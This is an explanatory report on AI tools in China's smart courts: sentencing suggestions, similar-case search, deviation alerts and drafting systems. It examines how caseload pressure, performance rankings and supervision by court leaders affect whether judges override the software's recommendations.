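# Performance pressure and judges' oversight of AI in China's smart courts

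## What are China's smart courts, and what would it mean for a judge to override one?

Smart courts (智慧法院) are Chinese courts that use digital and AI systems for filing, case management, legal research, drafting and the supervision of judges. The courts have built up these systems since the early 2010s. The software now finds earlier judgments on similar facts, suggests criminal sentences, drafts reasoning, and warns when a draft judgment differs too much from past ones. Any such output that points a judge to a result is a recommendation, and a judge who sees one and decides otherwise overrides it. Official policy allows this because it leaves the decision to the judge. It is harder to establish whether judges often do so. They have heavy caseloads, are scored on their performance and are watched by their court's leaders, and any of these pressures could make it easier to agree with the software.

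### The judge inside the court

China's courts have four levels: basic courts in districts and counties, intermediate courts in cities, high courts in the provinces and, at the top, the Supreme People's Court (SPC; 最高人民法院). The SPC decides few cases itself. In 2025 it accepted 29,154 of the 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases that came before Chinese courts, according to 最高人民法院 (2026), its annual work report to the national legislature. Its influence comes more from running the courts below it. It issues interpretations of the law, which lower courts may not do, and it chooses model cases, sets performance indicators and draws up the technology plans.

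According to the same work report, about 62% of the cases that courts concluded in 2025 were civil or commercial, 29% were enforcement matters and only 4% were criminal. Sentencing software is the easiest kind to study because its output is a number, but it can be used only in that 4% of cases.

A judge sits fairly low in a court's chain of command, which *Smart Courts, Smart Justice* (Papagianneas, 2024) compares to a bureaucracy. A single judge handles most routine cases, and a panel of three to seven judges hears others. The head of the division, the court's vice-presidents and its president rank above them. An adjudication committee made up of the court's leadership discusses difficult or sensitive cases.

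Until the mid-2010s, a judgment took effect only after a court leader had signed it, even if the leader had heard none of the evidence. From 2015, the Supreme People's Court took that power away and made judges answerable for life for their own decisions. A parallel reform capped the number of judges with power to decide cases, who are known as quota judges.

After the reform, leaders can still demand reports on four types of case: group disputes that may affect social stability, difficult cases with a large social impact, cases that may conflict with earlier decisions of the same or a higher court, and cases where someone has accused the judge of a violation. Guidance the SPC issued in 2021 allows leaders to read the file in such cases and ask the judge to reconsider, among other things. The third type matters for overriding the software, because a judge who departs from an earlier case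 it has found may give a division head grounds to step in.

Under Zhang Jun, the SPC's current president, superiors again routinely read judges' draft judgments. In leadership review (阅核), a division head or court president reads and approves certain drafts before the court issues them. Zhu (2026) notes in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* that Zhang has explained on video how this differs from the old sign-off system. The SPC counted 14.163 million cases under leadership review in 2025. Courts concluded 36.2 million cases that year, so the share may be near four in ten, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case. The SPC did not report how many drafts changed as a result.

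### From electronic files to language models

Sentencing software in China is older than the smart court programme. A district court in Zibo, Shandong, introduced such software in 2006, according to the University of Oxford's *China*, an overview of AI in the country's criminal justice system. The national effort began in 2013 with a five-year plan from the Supreme People's Court (SPC), and in its first years it mostly digitised paperwork. The SPC opened three national websites, one to stream trials, one to let parties follow their cases and one to publish judgments. The judgments site held more than 137 million decisions by November 2022, Papagianneas reports. Software introduced later to compare new cases with past ones needed an archive of this kind.

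The term "smart court" entered the SPC's work report in 2016. A year later the SPC defined it, in broad terms, as a court that handles all its business online, discloses its process as the law requires and offers intelligent services throughout. It left the details to local experiment, and courts partnered with technology companies to build their own systems. *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* (郑, 2025), a study of technology companies' role in judicial AI, lists Shanghai's 206 system for criminal cases, Beijing's "Wise Judge" and separate products in Jiangsu, Hebei and Chongqing. A finding about one city's tool therefore may not hold for another's.

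Large language models, which generate text, brought AI closer to the judgment. Shenzhen's courts began exploring them in 2023 and launched an AI-assisted trial system in 2024. In September 2024 a basic court in Zhuhai, also in Guangdong province, opened a platform based on its own model, the first from a basic court in China. The newest development is the AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a multi-step task with little instruction. Shenzhen's courts had moved to several agents working together by 2026, according to *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), a guide to agents in judicial work that the city's intermediate court wrote with three research institutions.

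Finder and Zhu noted in *What's New in the 2024 Supreme People's Court report* that "smart courts" appeared to have dropped out of the March 2024 work report, where the SPC wrote of "digital courts" (数字法院) instead. The 2026 report keeps the newer term and lists faster construction of digital courts among the year's tasks, though researchers still generally write about "smart courts". There is little sign that the programme ended when the name changed. The SPC is now moving all courts onto a single national platform, partly because the separately built local systems could not share data.

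### What counts as an override

By the definition above, a judge who never opened the search results has not overridden anything. This affects what anyone could count as an override, which also varies with what the tool shows on the screen.

Clerical tools sort electronic files, fill in case details, transcribe hearings and separate simple cases from complex ones. Correcting a transcript is hardly an override, because a transcript doesn't point to a result. But simple cases usually get a shorter procedure, so a judge who moves a case back to the complex track has, in a sense, rejected a recommendation about procedure.

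Similar-case retrieval is a search for earlier judgments on similar facts. Papagianneas describes how the SPC's Faxin system reads the electronic file, picks out the facts and the points in dispute, and assembles a summary "portrait" of the case. It then sends the judge matching cases, graded by authority, and the legal provisions that seem to apply. Courts require a search for some types of case, and Finder and Zhu report that judges must consult the People's Court Case Database, a collection of SPC-approved cases.

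Passing over a search result is a very weak form of disagreement. Ten results may point in different directions, leaving no single recommendation to depart from. The clear case would be a judge who reads a judgment that the system presents as similar and then decides the other way. Even then, the judge could be rejecting either the old judgment or the software's finding of similarity. A judge can also disagree earlier, by correcting the portrait before the search runs. That changes every result that follows, but a count of rejected search results would not include this correction.

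Sentence suggestions are more definite. In an example from the University of Oxford, a judge in a drunk-driving case selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage done, and the program displays the average sentence in past cases with similar features. The judge can disregard that average. An override then means giving a different sentence, and a researcher can measure the difference in months, though someone still has to decide how many months count as an override. If the software gives a range of three to five years, a judge can change a defendant's sentence by up to two years without overriding the suggestion.

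A deviation alert comes after the judge has drafted a judgment. The system compares the draft with past judgments or internal guidance and raises a warning if they differ by more than a set amount, as a platform at Jiangsu's high court does for sentencing. The judge overrides the alert by leaving the draft unchanged.

Overrides are hardest to identify when the AI drafts the reasoning. A judge might correct a date in the draft, replace the argument but keep the result, or reject both. Only the last clearly overrides the outcome. Counting edits doesn't show whether the judge overrode it, because a judge can reverse the result by changing one line or rewrite three pages and leave the result the same.

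These acts also require very different amounts of work from the judge. Ignoring a search result takes no time, but rejecting a draft means rewriting the passage and losing the time the tool had saved. The University of Oxford says the drafting system in Hainan's courts cuts the time spent on written judgments by 70%. It doesn't describe how this was measured, so the figure is best treated as an official claim, but if the true saving is even half as large, a judge who rejects a draft gives up a substantial amount of time.

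### What the SPC's rules allow

The SPC set out its position on judicial AI in December 2022 in *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (最高人民法院, 2022, Fafa [2022] 33), roughly "opinions on regulating and strengthening the judicial use of AI". The opinions have twenty articles and are broadly enthusiastic about AI. They set targets of a fairly complete judicial AI system by 2025 and high-level AI support throughout the judicial process by 2030.

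In Article 5, which bears on overriding, 最高人民法院 (2022) ruled that AI may not decide cases in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judicial personnel make the decisions, and whoever makes a decision is responsible for it. AI output may serve only as a reference for trial work and for the supervision and management of trials.

A suggested sentence on the judge's own screen is advice, but a division head who sees the same figure can use it to check the judge. The SPC classes deviation alerts as tools of court management. It lists them in article 10, on judicial management, with automatic patrols for irregular conduct and controls against corruption. Tools for similar cases and document drafting are in article 8, on handling cases, and clerical tools are in article 9.

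In its 2026 work report, the Supreme People's Court describes a single national platform with real-time access to trial data from the whole country. It also describes a shift from supervising cases afterward to issuing warnings during them and preventing problems beforehand. This is official policy, and it doesn't show how often court leaders look up a recommendation to question a judge. Still, a judge who is thinking of departing from a recommendation has reason to wonder who else can see it.

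Do judges have a right to decline the tools? On paper, yes. Article 5 gives every type of user the right to choose whether to use AI assistance and to stop using it at any time. The right looks thin, though. The University of Oxford classes the opinions as policy guidance, without the force of an enforceable regulation, and article 5 contains no procedure for a judge whose court insists. In article 18 the SPC also told courts to use publicity and training to draw their staff fully into the work. And the right concerns help that a user may take or leave. It is hard to see how a judge could invoke it to switch off a deviation alert, since the user of that tool is arguably the court's management. (That last point is an inference from the wording and the sorting of the tools.)

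Zhang Jun restated the principle when he presented the work report on 9 March 2026. He said that courts would develop AI systems for trials steadily and cautiously, that the systems would keep an "assistive" role, and that only judges could bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) described this as a red line on AI in courtrooms. The passage is a single sentence in the work report, directly after a promise to extend full-process supervision to every case. The SPC chose to repeat article 5's limits on AI's role but not the right to decline, though the omission probably means little because work reports are so condensed.

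The Shenzhen guide of May 2026 is stricter. 孟 and 刘 warn in it that judges may delegate too much to an agent, either because they misjudge what it can do or because it is convenient. Their example is a judge who orders the system to generate the judgment and skips fact-finding and legal reasoning. They want systems to block "judgment suggestions" and one-click conclusions, and to require human confirmation at every key decision point. Read literally, this would rule out some of the AI assistance with adjudication that the SPC encouraged for all types of case in 2022. But the guide is a reference text from one city's court and its research partners, and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

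### Having the power and using it

A judge's confirmation shows that the judge had the chance to disagree, but not that they seriously considered disagreeing. Two ideas from research on human judgment help explain how that chance can go unused.

Anchoring is the tendency for a number or answer seen first to pull later judgments toward it. Suppose a judge would have chosen 24 months from the file alone, but sees a recommendation of 36, thinks it too harsh and settles on 32. The judge has overridden the recommendation, but it has still added eight months to the sentence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A judge affected by it would approve the 36 months without forming a separate view. Counting overrides would reveal automation bias, at least in part, but would not reveal anchoring.

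There is some Chinese evidence of anchoring, but it concerns prosecutors. For *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin (2026) did fieldwork in Shanghai's procuratorate, the city's prosecution service. They report that prosecutors who see the AI's recommended sentence first find it very hard to move away from it, even where the facts of the case might justify doing so. They do not estimate the size of the effect. Judges may behave differently, since they come to a case later and usually also have a prosecutor's proposal in front of them.

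Neither idea covers a judge who checks the recommendation properly and concludes that it is wrong, but follows it anyway because an override would take an extra hour or bring questions from the division head. The cause is pressure rather than faulty reasoning, and to an observer the judge appears to agree with the recommendation.

A low override rate is therefore weak evidence on its own. If the tool's suggestion matches what the judge would have decided anyway in 95 out of 100 cases, an entirely independent judge would override it only five times. If it matches in only 70, a judge who overrides it five times has given way in 25 cases. Telling these situations apart requires knowing what judges thought before they saw the tool's suggestion, or comparing similar cases with and without the tool.

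Outsiders rarely get to study how automated tools influence judges' decisions as they handle cases. Papagianneas first planned his research around this question, but the pandemic closed off his access to China, and his attempts to reach people online petered out. In 2022, people who knew judges personally helped him get a short questionnaire to a few of them. One judge replied, and Papagianneas learned from his contacts that the others had not received permission from their superiors.

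## How much time does the caseload leave a judge for each case?

The time a Chinese judge has to check an AI recommendation depends mainly on how many cases arrive, because the number of judges barely changes. The judge quota (员额制) limits the number of judges but not the number of cases each one receives. The central government capped each province's judges at 39% of its court staff, according to The China Story's *Judicial (In)dependence Under Xi*, and those who were not readmitted under the quota stopped being judges. By 2017, when the reform was complete, China had fewer judges than before. Sun and Fu's *Of Judge Quota and Judicial Autonomy* describes the aim as professionalisation, meaning better-qualified judges with less political and bureaucratic control over their decisions.

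Caseload plays some part in the quota. China Justice Observer explains that the SPC tells each court to consider its caseload, population, types of case and number of assistants when deciding how many judges it needs. But if filings double in a few years, the court can't double its number of judges to match.

Caseloads were rising before the quota took full effect. Between 2011 and 2016, the average caseload per frontline judge rose from 79 to 113 nationwide and from 147 to 260 in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, according to *Many Cases, Few Judges, and the Vanishing Three-Judge Trial*. Later figures aren't strictly comparable because courts began turning assistant judges into judges' clerks in 2015, so fewer judges now handle the same cases, though each may have more help. Reformers wanted to lighten workloads, among other aims, according to *Court Personnel Management Reforms in China*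 (2026), but the 50 serving and former judges interviewed for that study between 2017 and 2023 said the load was still heavy.

### Do courts set targets for the number of cases?

Deadlines add to the pressure of heavy caseloads. Under the Civil Procedure Law, a court has six months to finish an ordinary first-instance civil case and three months to finish one in summary procedure, though it can get extensions. In practice, courts try to finish much faster.

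The best account of why is Zhang Qichen's *红利差异与组织失序* (2025), a field study of how unevenly the benefits of technology spread through one court. Zhang spent more than a year in a county court in northern China, which the study calls Anxian, and returned in 2024 and 2025. An official in the court's enforcement division said in an interview that a limit set from above on one type of closure was easy to meet, but that average closing time was hard because courts had become fiercely competitive over it. In the previous week's ranking, some other county courts averaged just over 40 days, which the official did not believe was possible with normal handling. The official said the end of the month was near and the division would again have to find ways to close cases.

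So the numerical targets apply to a court's rates and times. Neither Zhang Qichen nor the SPC describes a fixed number of cases that each judge must close, though some courts may set one internally. The SPC's account of its October 2026 data meeting also focuses on courts' performance. It reports that all the trial-quality indicators with a set range were within that range, and that Zhang Jun told officials to make sure courts completed the year's trial and enforcement work.

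A court that competes on closing time hardly needs a quota per judge. Civil judges in Anxian closed an average of 407 cases each in 2024, or about 34 a month. If 34 new cases arrive every month, a judge who closes only 25 builds up a backlog, and the court's average closing time gets worse. The average civil case there took 40 days, less than half of what summary procedure allows. For most cases, then, the ranking probably presses harder than the law does. (This is an inference from the averages. A difficult case can still run into the legal deadline.)

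### The national count

The SPC's lower total for 2025 does not show a large fall in cases. The SPC's 2024 work report gave 45.574 million cases received in 2023, and Xinhua's *Chinese courts see significant progress in case backlog reduction in 2024* (2025) put the 2024 figure at over 46 million. The 2026 work report gives 37.486 million for 2025 and describes this as an increase of 10.8%.

Mediation explains the difference. Courts used to mediate disputes before formally filing them, but since 2025 they have filed first and mediated afterwards. The 2025 total excludes disputes that early mediation settled, and the SPC removed successfully mediated disputes from the 2024 figure to make the two years comparable. Dividing the 2025 total of 37.486 million by 1.108 gives about 33.8 million for 2024 on the new basis, so the caseload rose by roughly 3.7 million. The other 12 million or so in the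 old 2024 figure were presumably mostly mediated disputes.

In the same year, the SPC and the staffing authorities reallocated 1,353 posts to the busiest basic courts. The posts, which were not necessarily for judges, amounted to one for every 2,700 additional cases. The SPC still lists "many cases, few judges" among its unsolved problems.

Growth was much slower in the first nine months of 2026. Courts accepted 32.7 million cases, 1.48% more than a year earlier, according to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026). Civil and commercial cases fell by 0.94%, while enforcement cases, in which a winning party asks the court to make the other side pay or comply, rose by 10.12%. The Supreme People's Court separately reported another 4.36 million disputes settled by early mediation.

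Scaling these figures up to a full year would be risky. A rise of 1.48% implies about 32.2 million cases in the same months of 2025, which would leave only 5.3 million for the last quarter of that year. Courts may take in fewer cases towards the end of the year, or the quarterly and annual series may count different things. Li (2026), in *2023年1月至2026年9月全国法院结案1.61亿件*, reports 166 million cases received since January 2023, but this total is no better a guide to the trend because it spans the change in counting.

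### Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge

Some of the highest reported caseloads per judge come from Shenzhen, where an AI-assisted trial system began operating in 2024. Judges there handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the average in Guangdong province. These are the court's own claims, made in a social media post that Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*.

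China Daily's earlier report *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) said that Shenzhen had 1,173 judges and more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 per judge. By that measure, the increase to 744 is about a quarter rather than a half. The two starting figures may cover different years, or count different cases or judges, and it isn't clear which is the better baseline.

The same article reports that in July to September 2024, just after the system's introduction, civil and commercial judges each resolved 49 cases a month, up from 33 the previous year. Cases resolved per judge therefore rose by 48.5%, while the total number resolved rose by only 31%. If both comparisons cover the same months, about 12% fewer judges were sharing the work, and some of the increase per judge came from that reduction rather than from the software.

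Shenzhen's figures also lack a control group. The provincial average can't serve as one because it covers only 2025 and doesn't show how much other courts changed since 2024. If judges elsewhere in Guangdong also took on 200 more cases each, the AI system explains little of Shenzhen's increase. A jump in filings would also raise the figure, with or without AI, because judges can only resolve the cases that people bring.

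### What this means in hours

If a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year and spends all 2,000 hours on cases, dividing those hours by the annual caseload gives the average time available for each case. That time has to cover reading the file, holding the hearing, deciding the case and writing the judgment.

| Judges | Cases per judge per year | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide, 2016 (*Many Cases, Few Judges*) | 113 | 17 h 42 min |
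| Zhejiang, 2016 (*Many Cases, Few Judges*) | 260 | 7 h 42 min |
| Guangdong, 2025 (implied by Zheng) | 483 | 4 h 8 min |
| Shenzhen, 2024 (implied by Zheng) | 495 | 4 h 2 min |
| Shenzhen, earlier report (China Daily) | about 600 | 3 h 20 min |
| Shenzhen, 2025 (Zheng) | 744 | 2 h 41 min |

These are rough estimates, and 2,000 hours is probably too high unless judges work a lot of overtime. If meetings, training and administration take a quarter of that time, the last figure drops to about two hours. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the work of clerks and assistants. It also treats all cases alike, though an uncontested loan claim may take minutes and a construction dispute several days. A panel case takes the time of at least three people.

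Drafting help may make up for some of the lost time. According to China Daily, Shenzhen's system cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. If each case needs one such document and the judge used to write it, then on the court's own baseline of 495 cases, a judge once had about 3 hours 2 minutes per case for everything except drafting, and had about 2 hours 36 minutes in 2025. On these assumptions, the tool made up for most of the lost time, but the judge still had about 26 minutes less per case to read, listen and think.

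The other baseline reverses the result. A judge with 600 cases had 2 hours 20 minutes left after drafting, so the 2025 figure is a gain of about 16 minutes. Whether Shenzhen's judges have more or less time to deliberate than before depends on which official baseline is right. Any time saved elsewhere would also help, since the system covers 85 procedures, not only drafting. But both baselines may already include some months of AI use, in which case drafting time fell less between the two years than assumed here.

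Either way, a judge has little time for each case compared with the time an override can take. A judge who doubts a recommendation and spends an extra hour on the file has used more than a third of the average time for a case in Shenzhen, and has to take that hour from other cases or work into the evening. Some evidence from the United States suggests that busy reviewers intervene less. *Workload, Legal Doctrine, and Judicial Review* cites a 2011 study by Huang in which federal appeals courts flooded with cases became less likely to overrule the courts below. Those judges were reviewing other judges' decisions, so the finding is at most suggestive about how judges review software's recommendations.

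### Where the saved time goes

If a tool saves a judge an hour, the judge can spend it on the same case or on another one. The Shenzhen court presents the benefit mostly as more cases per judge, so by its own account much of the saved time has gone into handling more cases. To show that some of it went back into deliberation, a researcher would need to record how judges spend their hours before and after a court adopts a tool, and ideally compare them with judges in similar courts that did not adopt it.

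*Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025) uses the largest relevant dataset, 66 million case documents from 26 provinces, but these data can't establish how much time judges have for each case. The paper, an incomplete draft whose results may change, studies software that assigns cases to judges. From 2014 to 2020, eight of these provinces replaced assignment by court staff with random assignment, and 18 replaced it with machine-learning systems that match cases to judges. Zuo compared court divisions that had switched with divisions that had not yet switched.

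Random assignment lowered an index of court performance, based on cases processed, appeals and reversals, by 0.054 on a standardised scale. It lowered an index of judges' effort, based on the length of judgments and the legal provisions in them, by 0.114. Machine-learning assignment changed neither index significantly. Zuo attributes the declines to experienced judges no longer getting the more complex cases under random assignment. If that is right, the problem is partly which judges get the complex cases, as well as the average time per case.

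The flat result for machine learning is only weak evidence that saved time did not go into deliberation. Assignment software mainly saves work for the people who used to hand out the cases, and Zuo did not measure anyone's hours. The data also leave out enforcement. Judges can think harder about a case, especially a simple one, without writing a longer judgment.

The Anxian court's figures are more detailed, but they cover a single court with no comparison group. Its main systems were in place by 2019. Over the next five years, the civil cases it received rose from 8,787 to 17,009, and the cases closed per civil judge rose from 217 to 407. The average civil case took 78.5 days in 2019 and 40.4 in 2024, a cut of 48.6%. (Zhang Qichen writes 51.42%, which is the share of the time that remained.) By the same calculation as before, working time per case fell from about 9 hours 14 minutes to 4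 hours 55 minutes. Judges would have as much time left over as in 2019 only if tools and assistants saved them more than four hours per case.

That seems like a lot, and much of the saved time probably went into new cases. Some of those cases may exist because of the technology. Zhang Qichen links the rapid growth in filings after 2020 to the spread of online court services, which make it easier to sue.

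The share of appealed cases that higher courts changed or sent back, the usual measure of judgment quality, fell from 1.88% in 2019 to 0.78% in 2024. But petitions (信访), which are complaints to the authorities outside the appeal process, rose from 1.7 per civil judge in 2018 to 9.5 in 2024, and surveys found that satisfaction with the court was falling. Zhang Qichen attributes this to judges keeping up their speed by not explaining the law and their reasoning to the parties. The judgments were legally sound, but the losing side often did not accept them. In 2022, 53% of first-instance civil cases led to an application for enforcement, more than twice the share in 2018. The enforcement rate is an indirect sign of hurried work, and it would also rise if a weak economy left more debtors unable to pay.

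Enforcement staff gained least from the technology because much of their work happens outside the office. A court can block the transfer of a debtor's car online, but someone still has to go and find the car. The average enforcement case took 115.3 days in 2019 and 113.5 in 2024, a drop of only 1.5%. The average for 2023 was 66 days, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the end year chosen. Meanwhile, the filing and trial divisions were sending cases on more quickly, and the enforcement division, which already had the most senior judges and assistants, fell behind.

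The staff coped by closing cases based on a computer search. A team looks for the debtor's assets through an SPC system. If the search finds nothing and the creditor has no leads, the team closes the case provisionally (终本). The SPC's rules allow closure on this basis. Zhang Qichen found that a thorough investigation could have resolved some of these cases. A deputy director in the division complained that staff were stuck doing paperwork in the system and had no time to go out, so cases looked closed though nobody had enforced anything.

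Enforcement staff who get an empty search result are in a similar position to a judge with a recommendation on the screen, although they aren't deciding a case and the result doesn't suggest a judgment. They can accept the output and finish within the rules, or question it and spend days they don't have.

Some of these cases led to petitions. According to Zhang Qichen's tallies, the court's own reviewers found fault with the handling of 29 of the 135 enforcement cases that drew petitions in 2022, 30 of 167 in 2023 and 133 of 264 in 2024. People who petition are not a random sample, so these figures don't give an error rate for enforcement as a whole. In 2022 each petition took an average of 12 days to clear, and Zhang Qichen writes that the judge responsible had no time for other cases until it was done.

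## What happens when a draft judgment departs from what the system expects?

In courts that use deviation alerts, a judge whose draft departs from the expected result may have to account for the difference before the court issues the judgment. After a warning, the judge can revise the draft, explain it or refer the case upward. Revising is the quickest option and may take only a minute.

### From the case file to the warning

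Published accounts describe different courts, and each covers only part of this process. The sequence below combines them, so it may not match any one court exactly.

The Faxin system and the "judge e-assistant" in Jiangxi province both begin by extracting facts from the electronic file. According to Papagianneas's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* (China Brief, 2021), the Jiangxi platform indexes scanned documents, checks the parties' details against other databases, and sends the judge laws, guiding cases and similar cases. Its developers wanted to lighten judges' work, but it also records the decisions made at each procedural step, and the court can use those records for supervision. This account relies on the courts' own case study, so it is an official claim about what the platform does.

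The next step is to select comparable cases. Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar. Their definition affects every later step, because a different pool of cases gives a different average.

Fan Chuanming (2024), in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, a study of how Chinese courts manage trials, describes a court that builds a model judgment from data on similar cases. The system compares the judge's draft with this model and issues a warning if they differ substantially. Other courts attach checklists to particular stages of a case. The checklists contain legal rules, model cases and the court's own summary of good practice, so a judge could presumably trigger a warning without breaking any law.

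In Fan's account, the system not only warns the judge but also prompts court leaders to step in. The courts of Yibin, in Sichuan province, have an especially strict version. Each court chooses which types of case to flag, and the platform alerts a higher-ranked court, where a person decides whether the case needs supervision. If the platform detects an improper step, it can freeze the case until the court president allows it to continue. But as China Brief describes them, these triggers are types of case and procedural steps, so the Yibin platform is evidence of how a warning can reach a judge's superiors, not of how a court calculates a deviation.

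The evidence for the last step, in which the judge has to respond, comes mainly from Luo's fieldwork and document analysis. He reports that judges must justify deviations to court leadership before they can proceed, and that some platforms propose corrections automatically. In his view, this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. At one court in Jiangsu, judges described a drafting platform as offering "multiple-choice justice". Luo doesn't say how many people he interviewed or name the courts, so his findings are good evidence that the practice exists, but not of how common it is.

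Shanghai's courts may have been less advanced than their reputation suggests. In *从经验理性到数字理性* (2024), Xiao, Ji and Niu, who work at the city's Hongkou District court, examine platforms that push similar cases to judges. They find problems with the data, the algorithms and the way judges cite the results. The remedies they propose include a warning system for deviating judgments, built by modelling particular kinds of situation. They present it as an addition, which suggests that the platforms they had in mind did not yet have adequate monitoring models. The paper is a proposal and does not measure how Shanghai's digital courts handle alerts.

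### How to measure a deviation

The most detailed public calculation comes from Wu Yuhao's 2021 study of the limits of sentencing discretion, *量刑自由裁量权的边界*. It covers 340 presiding judges and 47,655 prison sentences that Beijing's basic courts imposed for five common crimes between 2014 and 2020.

Wu first divided the variation in sentences into a part between judges and a part among the cases of the same judge. The share that goes with the judge's identity is:

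variance between judges ÷ (variance between judges + variance within each judge's cases)

For theft, this is 18.08 ÷ (18.08 + 214.20), or 7.8%. The square root of the variance between judges is a more practical figure because it gives the typical gap between judges in months.

| Crime | Sentences | Judges | Share linked to judge | Typical gap between judges | Judges beyond 1 SD | Judges beyond 2 SD |
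|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 23,300 | 275 | 7.8% | 4.3 months | 23.6% | 7.3% |
| Fraud | 6,300 | 231 | 6.1% | 11.2 months | 26.4% | 6.1% |
| Intentional injury | 12,835 | 262 | 11.3% | 4.8 months | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Robbery | 1,763 | 156 | 7.0% | 10.3 months | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Traffic offences | 3,457 | 216 | 5.3% | 2.8 months | 23.1% | 6.9% |

(SD means standard deviation, a measure of spread.)

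The judge's identity is linked to only 6% of the variation in fraud sentences, but those sentences vary so much overall that the typical gap between judges is still more than 11 months. The percentages also don't isolate judges' discretion, because this part of the calculation, as Wu describes it, doesn't adjust for the facts of each case. The judges sit in different district courts, and some may get more serious thefts.

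A second calculation does adjust for the facts. Wu modelled each sentence, in months, as the sum of a baseline, the effects of factors such as the amount stolen or a confession, and a term for each judge. A judge whose term is 3 gives sentences three months longer than the average for similar facts. To compare judges' terms across crimes, Wu subtracted the average term for the crime from each judge's term and divided the result by the standard deviation of the judges' terms.

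The last two columns of the table show how many judges exceed a limit of one or two standard deviations. Harsh outliers outnumber lenient ones for every crime. With the limit at one standard deviation, 73 judges are outliers for at least two crimes, and five of them for at least four. Wu thinks judges who are outliers for several crimes most need attention, since an outlier for only one may just interpret a particular sentencing factor differently.

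I would expect any such limit to flag some judges however similar they were to each other.

If every judge moved halfway toward the average, the standard deviation would also halve, and the same share of judges would still exceed a limit set in standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, about a third of judges always fall outside one standard deviation and about one in 20 outside two. The number of flagged judges therefore depends largely on where the court sets the limit, and is not a count of judges who made mistakes.

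Chance can also produce differences between judges who have few cases. The average judge in the sample handled only 11 robbery sentences. Individual robbery sentences have a standard deviation of 37 months, so a judge's average over 11 of them would vary by about 11 months by chance alone, which is as large as the typical gap between judges. Adjusting for the facts of each case reduces this figure, but probably not to zero. For theft, with 85 sentences per judge, the same calculation gives only 1.6 months.

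Wu's method scores judges over several years, but an alert on a single draft needs a prediction for that case. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of AI assistance for judges, attempts something closer to this. It used 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges, to build four neural networks that predict a sentence from the text of a judgment. It calculated the gap in each case by subtracting the actual sentence from the prediction. For each crime, it then divided the median size of the gap by the median sentence to get an index. If the median sentence were 20 months and the median gap five months, the index would be 0.25.

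The index was highest for trading in obscene materials for profit, harbouring offenders and misappropriating funds. The researchers treat a high value as a sign of possible sentencing deviation, but it could equally mean that these crimes depend on details the model handles badly. The researchers asked legal experts to check two flagged cases, which is far too few to estimate how often the method wrongly flags a case.

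The networks also rely on the judge's own account, since their input is the judgment's statement of facts and the court's reasoning. Such a model could detect a sentence that doesn't fit the stated reasons, but it would be much worse at detecting when a judge got the facts wrong and then sentenced consistently with them.

### An invented theft case

This example and its numbers are invented. A court's software extracts the amount stolen, a previous conviction and a confession from a theft file. It finds 200 similar cases with an average sentence of 20 months and a standard deviation of 4 months. The court allows drafts to differ from the average by up to 1.5 standard deviations, or 6 months, so any draft sentence between 14 and 26 months passes.

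The judge drafts a sentence of 10 months because the defendant stole to pay for a child's operation. The deviation is (10 − 20) ÷ 4, or −2.5, and the system issues a warning. The judge can either raise the sentence to 14 months, which clears the warning at once but makes the defendant serve four more months, or keep it at 10 months and defend it to the division head.

The judge might also notice that the software missed the defendant's repayment of the victim. With repayment included, the average in similar cases falls to 16 months. If the spread stays the same, the deviation is −1.5, exactly at the limit, and the warning disappears although the sentence hasn't changed. Checking the extracted facts can therefore matter as much as arguing about the result, but the judge has to go back to the case file to do it.

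If another judge overlooked both the repayment and the operation and drafted a 25-month sentence for the same defendant, the system would compare it with the original average of 20 months and give no warning.

### When judges must look for similar cases

The SPC's national rules on similar-case retrieval took effect on 31 July 2020. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) lists four situations in which judges must search: when they propose to take the case to a specialist judges' meeting or the adjudication committee, when the legal principles are unclear or conflicting, when a court president or division head demands it, and when other circumstances call for it. Most routine cases, where the law is clear, do not require a search unless a court leader demands one.

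The judge in charge is responsible for the search. The search starts with the SPC's guiding cases, then moves to the SPC's model cases and judgments, then to cases from the province's high court, and finally to those from other higher courts in the area and the judge's own court. Apart from guiding cases, the judge gives priority to cases from the last three years. Once the judge finds a suitable case at one level, the search can stop.

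Judges should follow guiding cases unless these conflict with later law or judicial interpretations. Other similar cases are only for reference, so a judge who departs from one is acting within the rules, though doing so may have procedural consequences.

The definition of a similar case requires similarity in basic facts, points in dispute, legal issues and other respects. Sixth Tone calls this wording relatively vague and likely to cause controversy in difficult cases. Judges are also most likely to need a search in those cases.

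Finder reports in *Update on the People's Court Case Database* that the database, which a case search must now include, held 4,338 edited cases about ten months after its launch in 2024. She asked a small, unscientific sample of experienced judges about it. They found it helpful, but several said it had too few cases in any one area for a proper comparison, and one complained that the summaries left out too many facts. Missing facts make it hard to tell whether a new case is a real exception.

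### Where a disputed case goes

A judge who doesn't follow the standard in similar cases may have to ask court leaders for supervision, or take the case to a specialist judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. Fan traces these consequences to SPC rules from 2020. He argues that similar cases, originally an aid to legal reasoning, have become a tool for managing judges.

The judge or panel doesn't have to accept the advice of the specialist judges' meeting. Fan's *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* (2024), on the supervisory powers of court leaders, lists the possible consequences of rejecting it: a note in the case system, supervision by leaders, a demand that the panel reconsider, and referral to the adjudication committee. The panel must carry out the committee's decision.

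A case usually reaches the committee by passing from the division head to a vice-president and then to the president, any of whom can delay it. The president can also send a case there without a request from the panel. So a leader who disagrees with a draft can't formally rewrite the result, but can move the case to the committee, which has that power.

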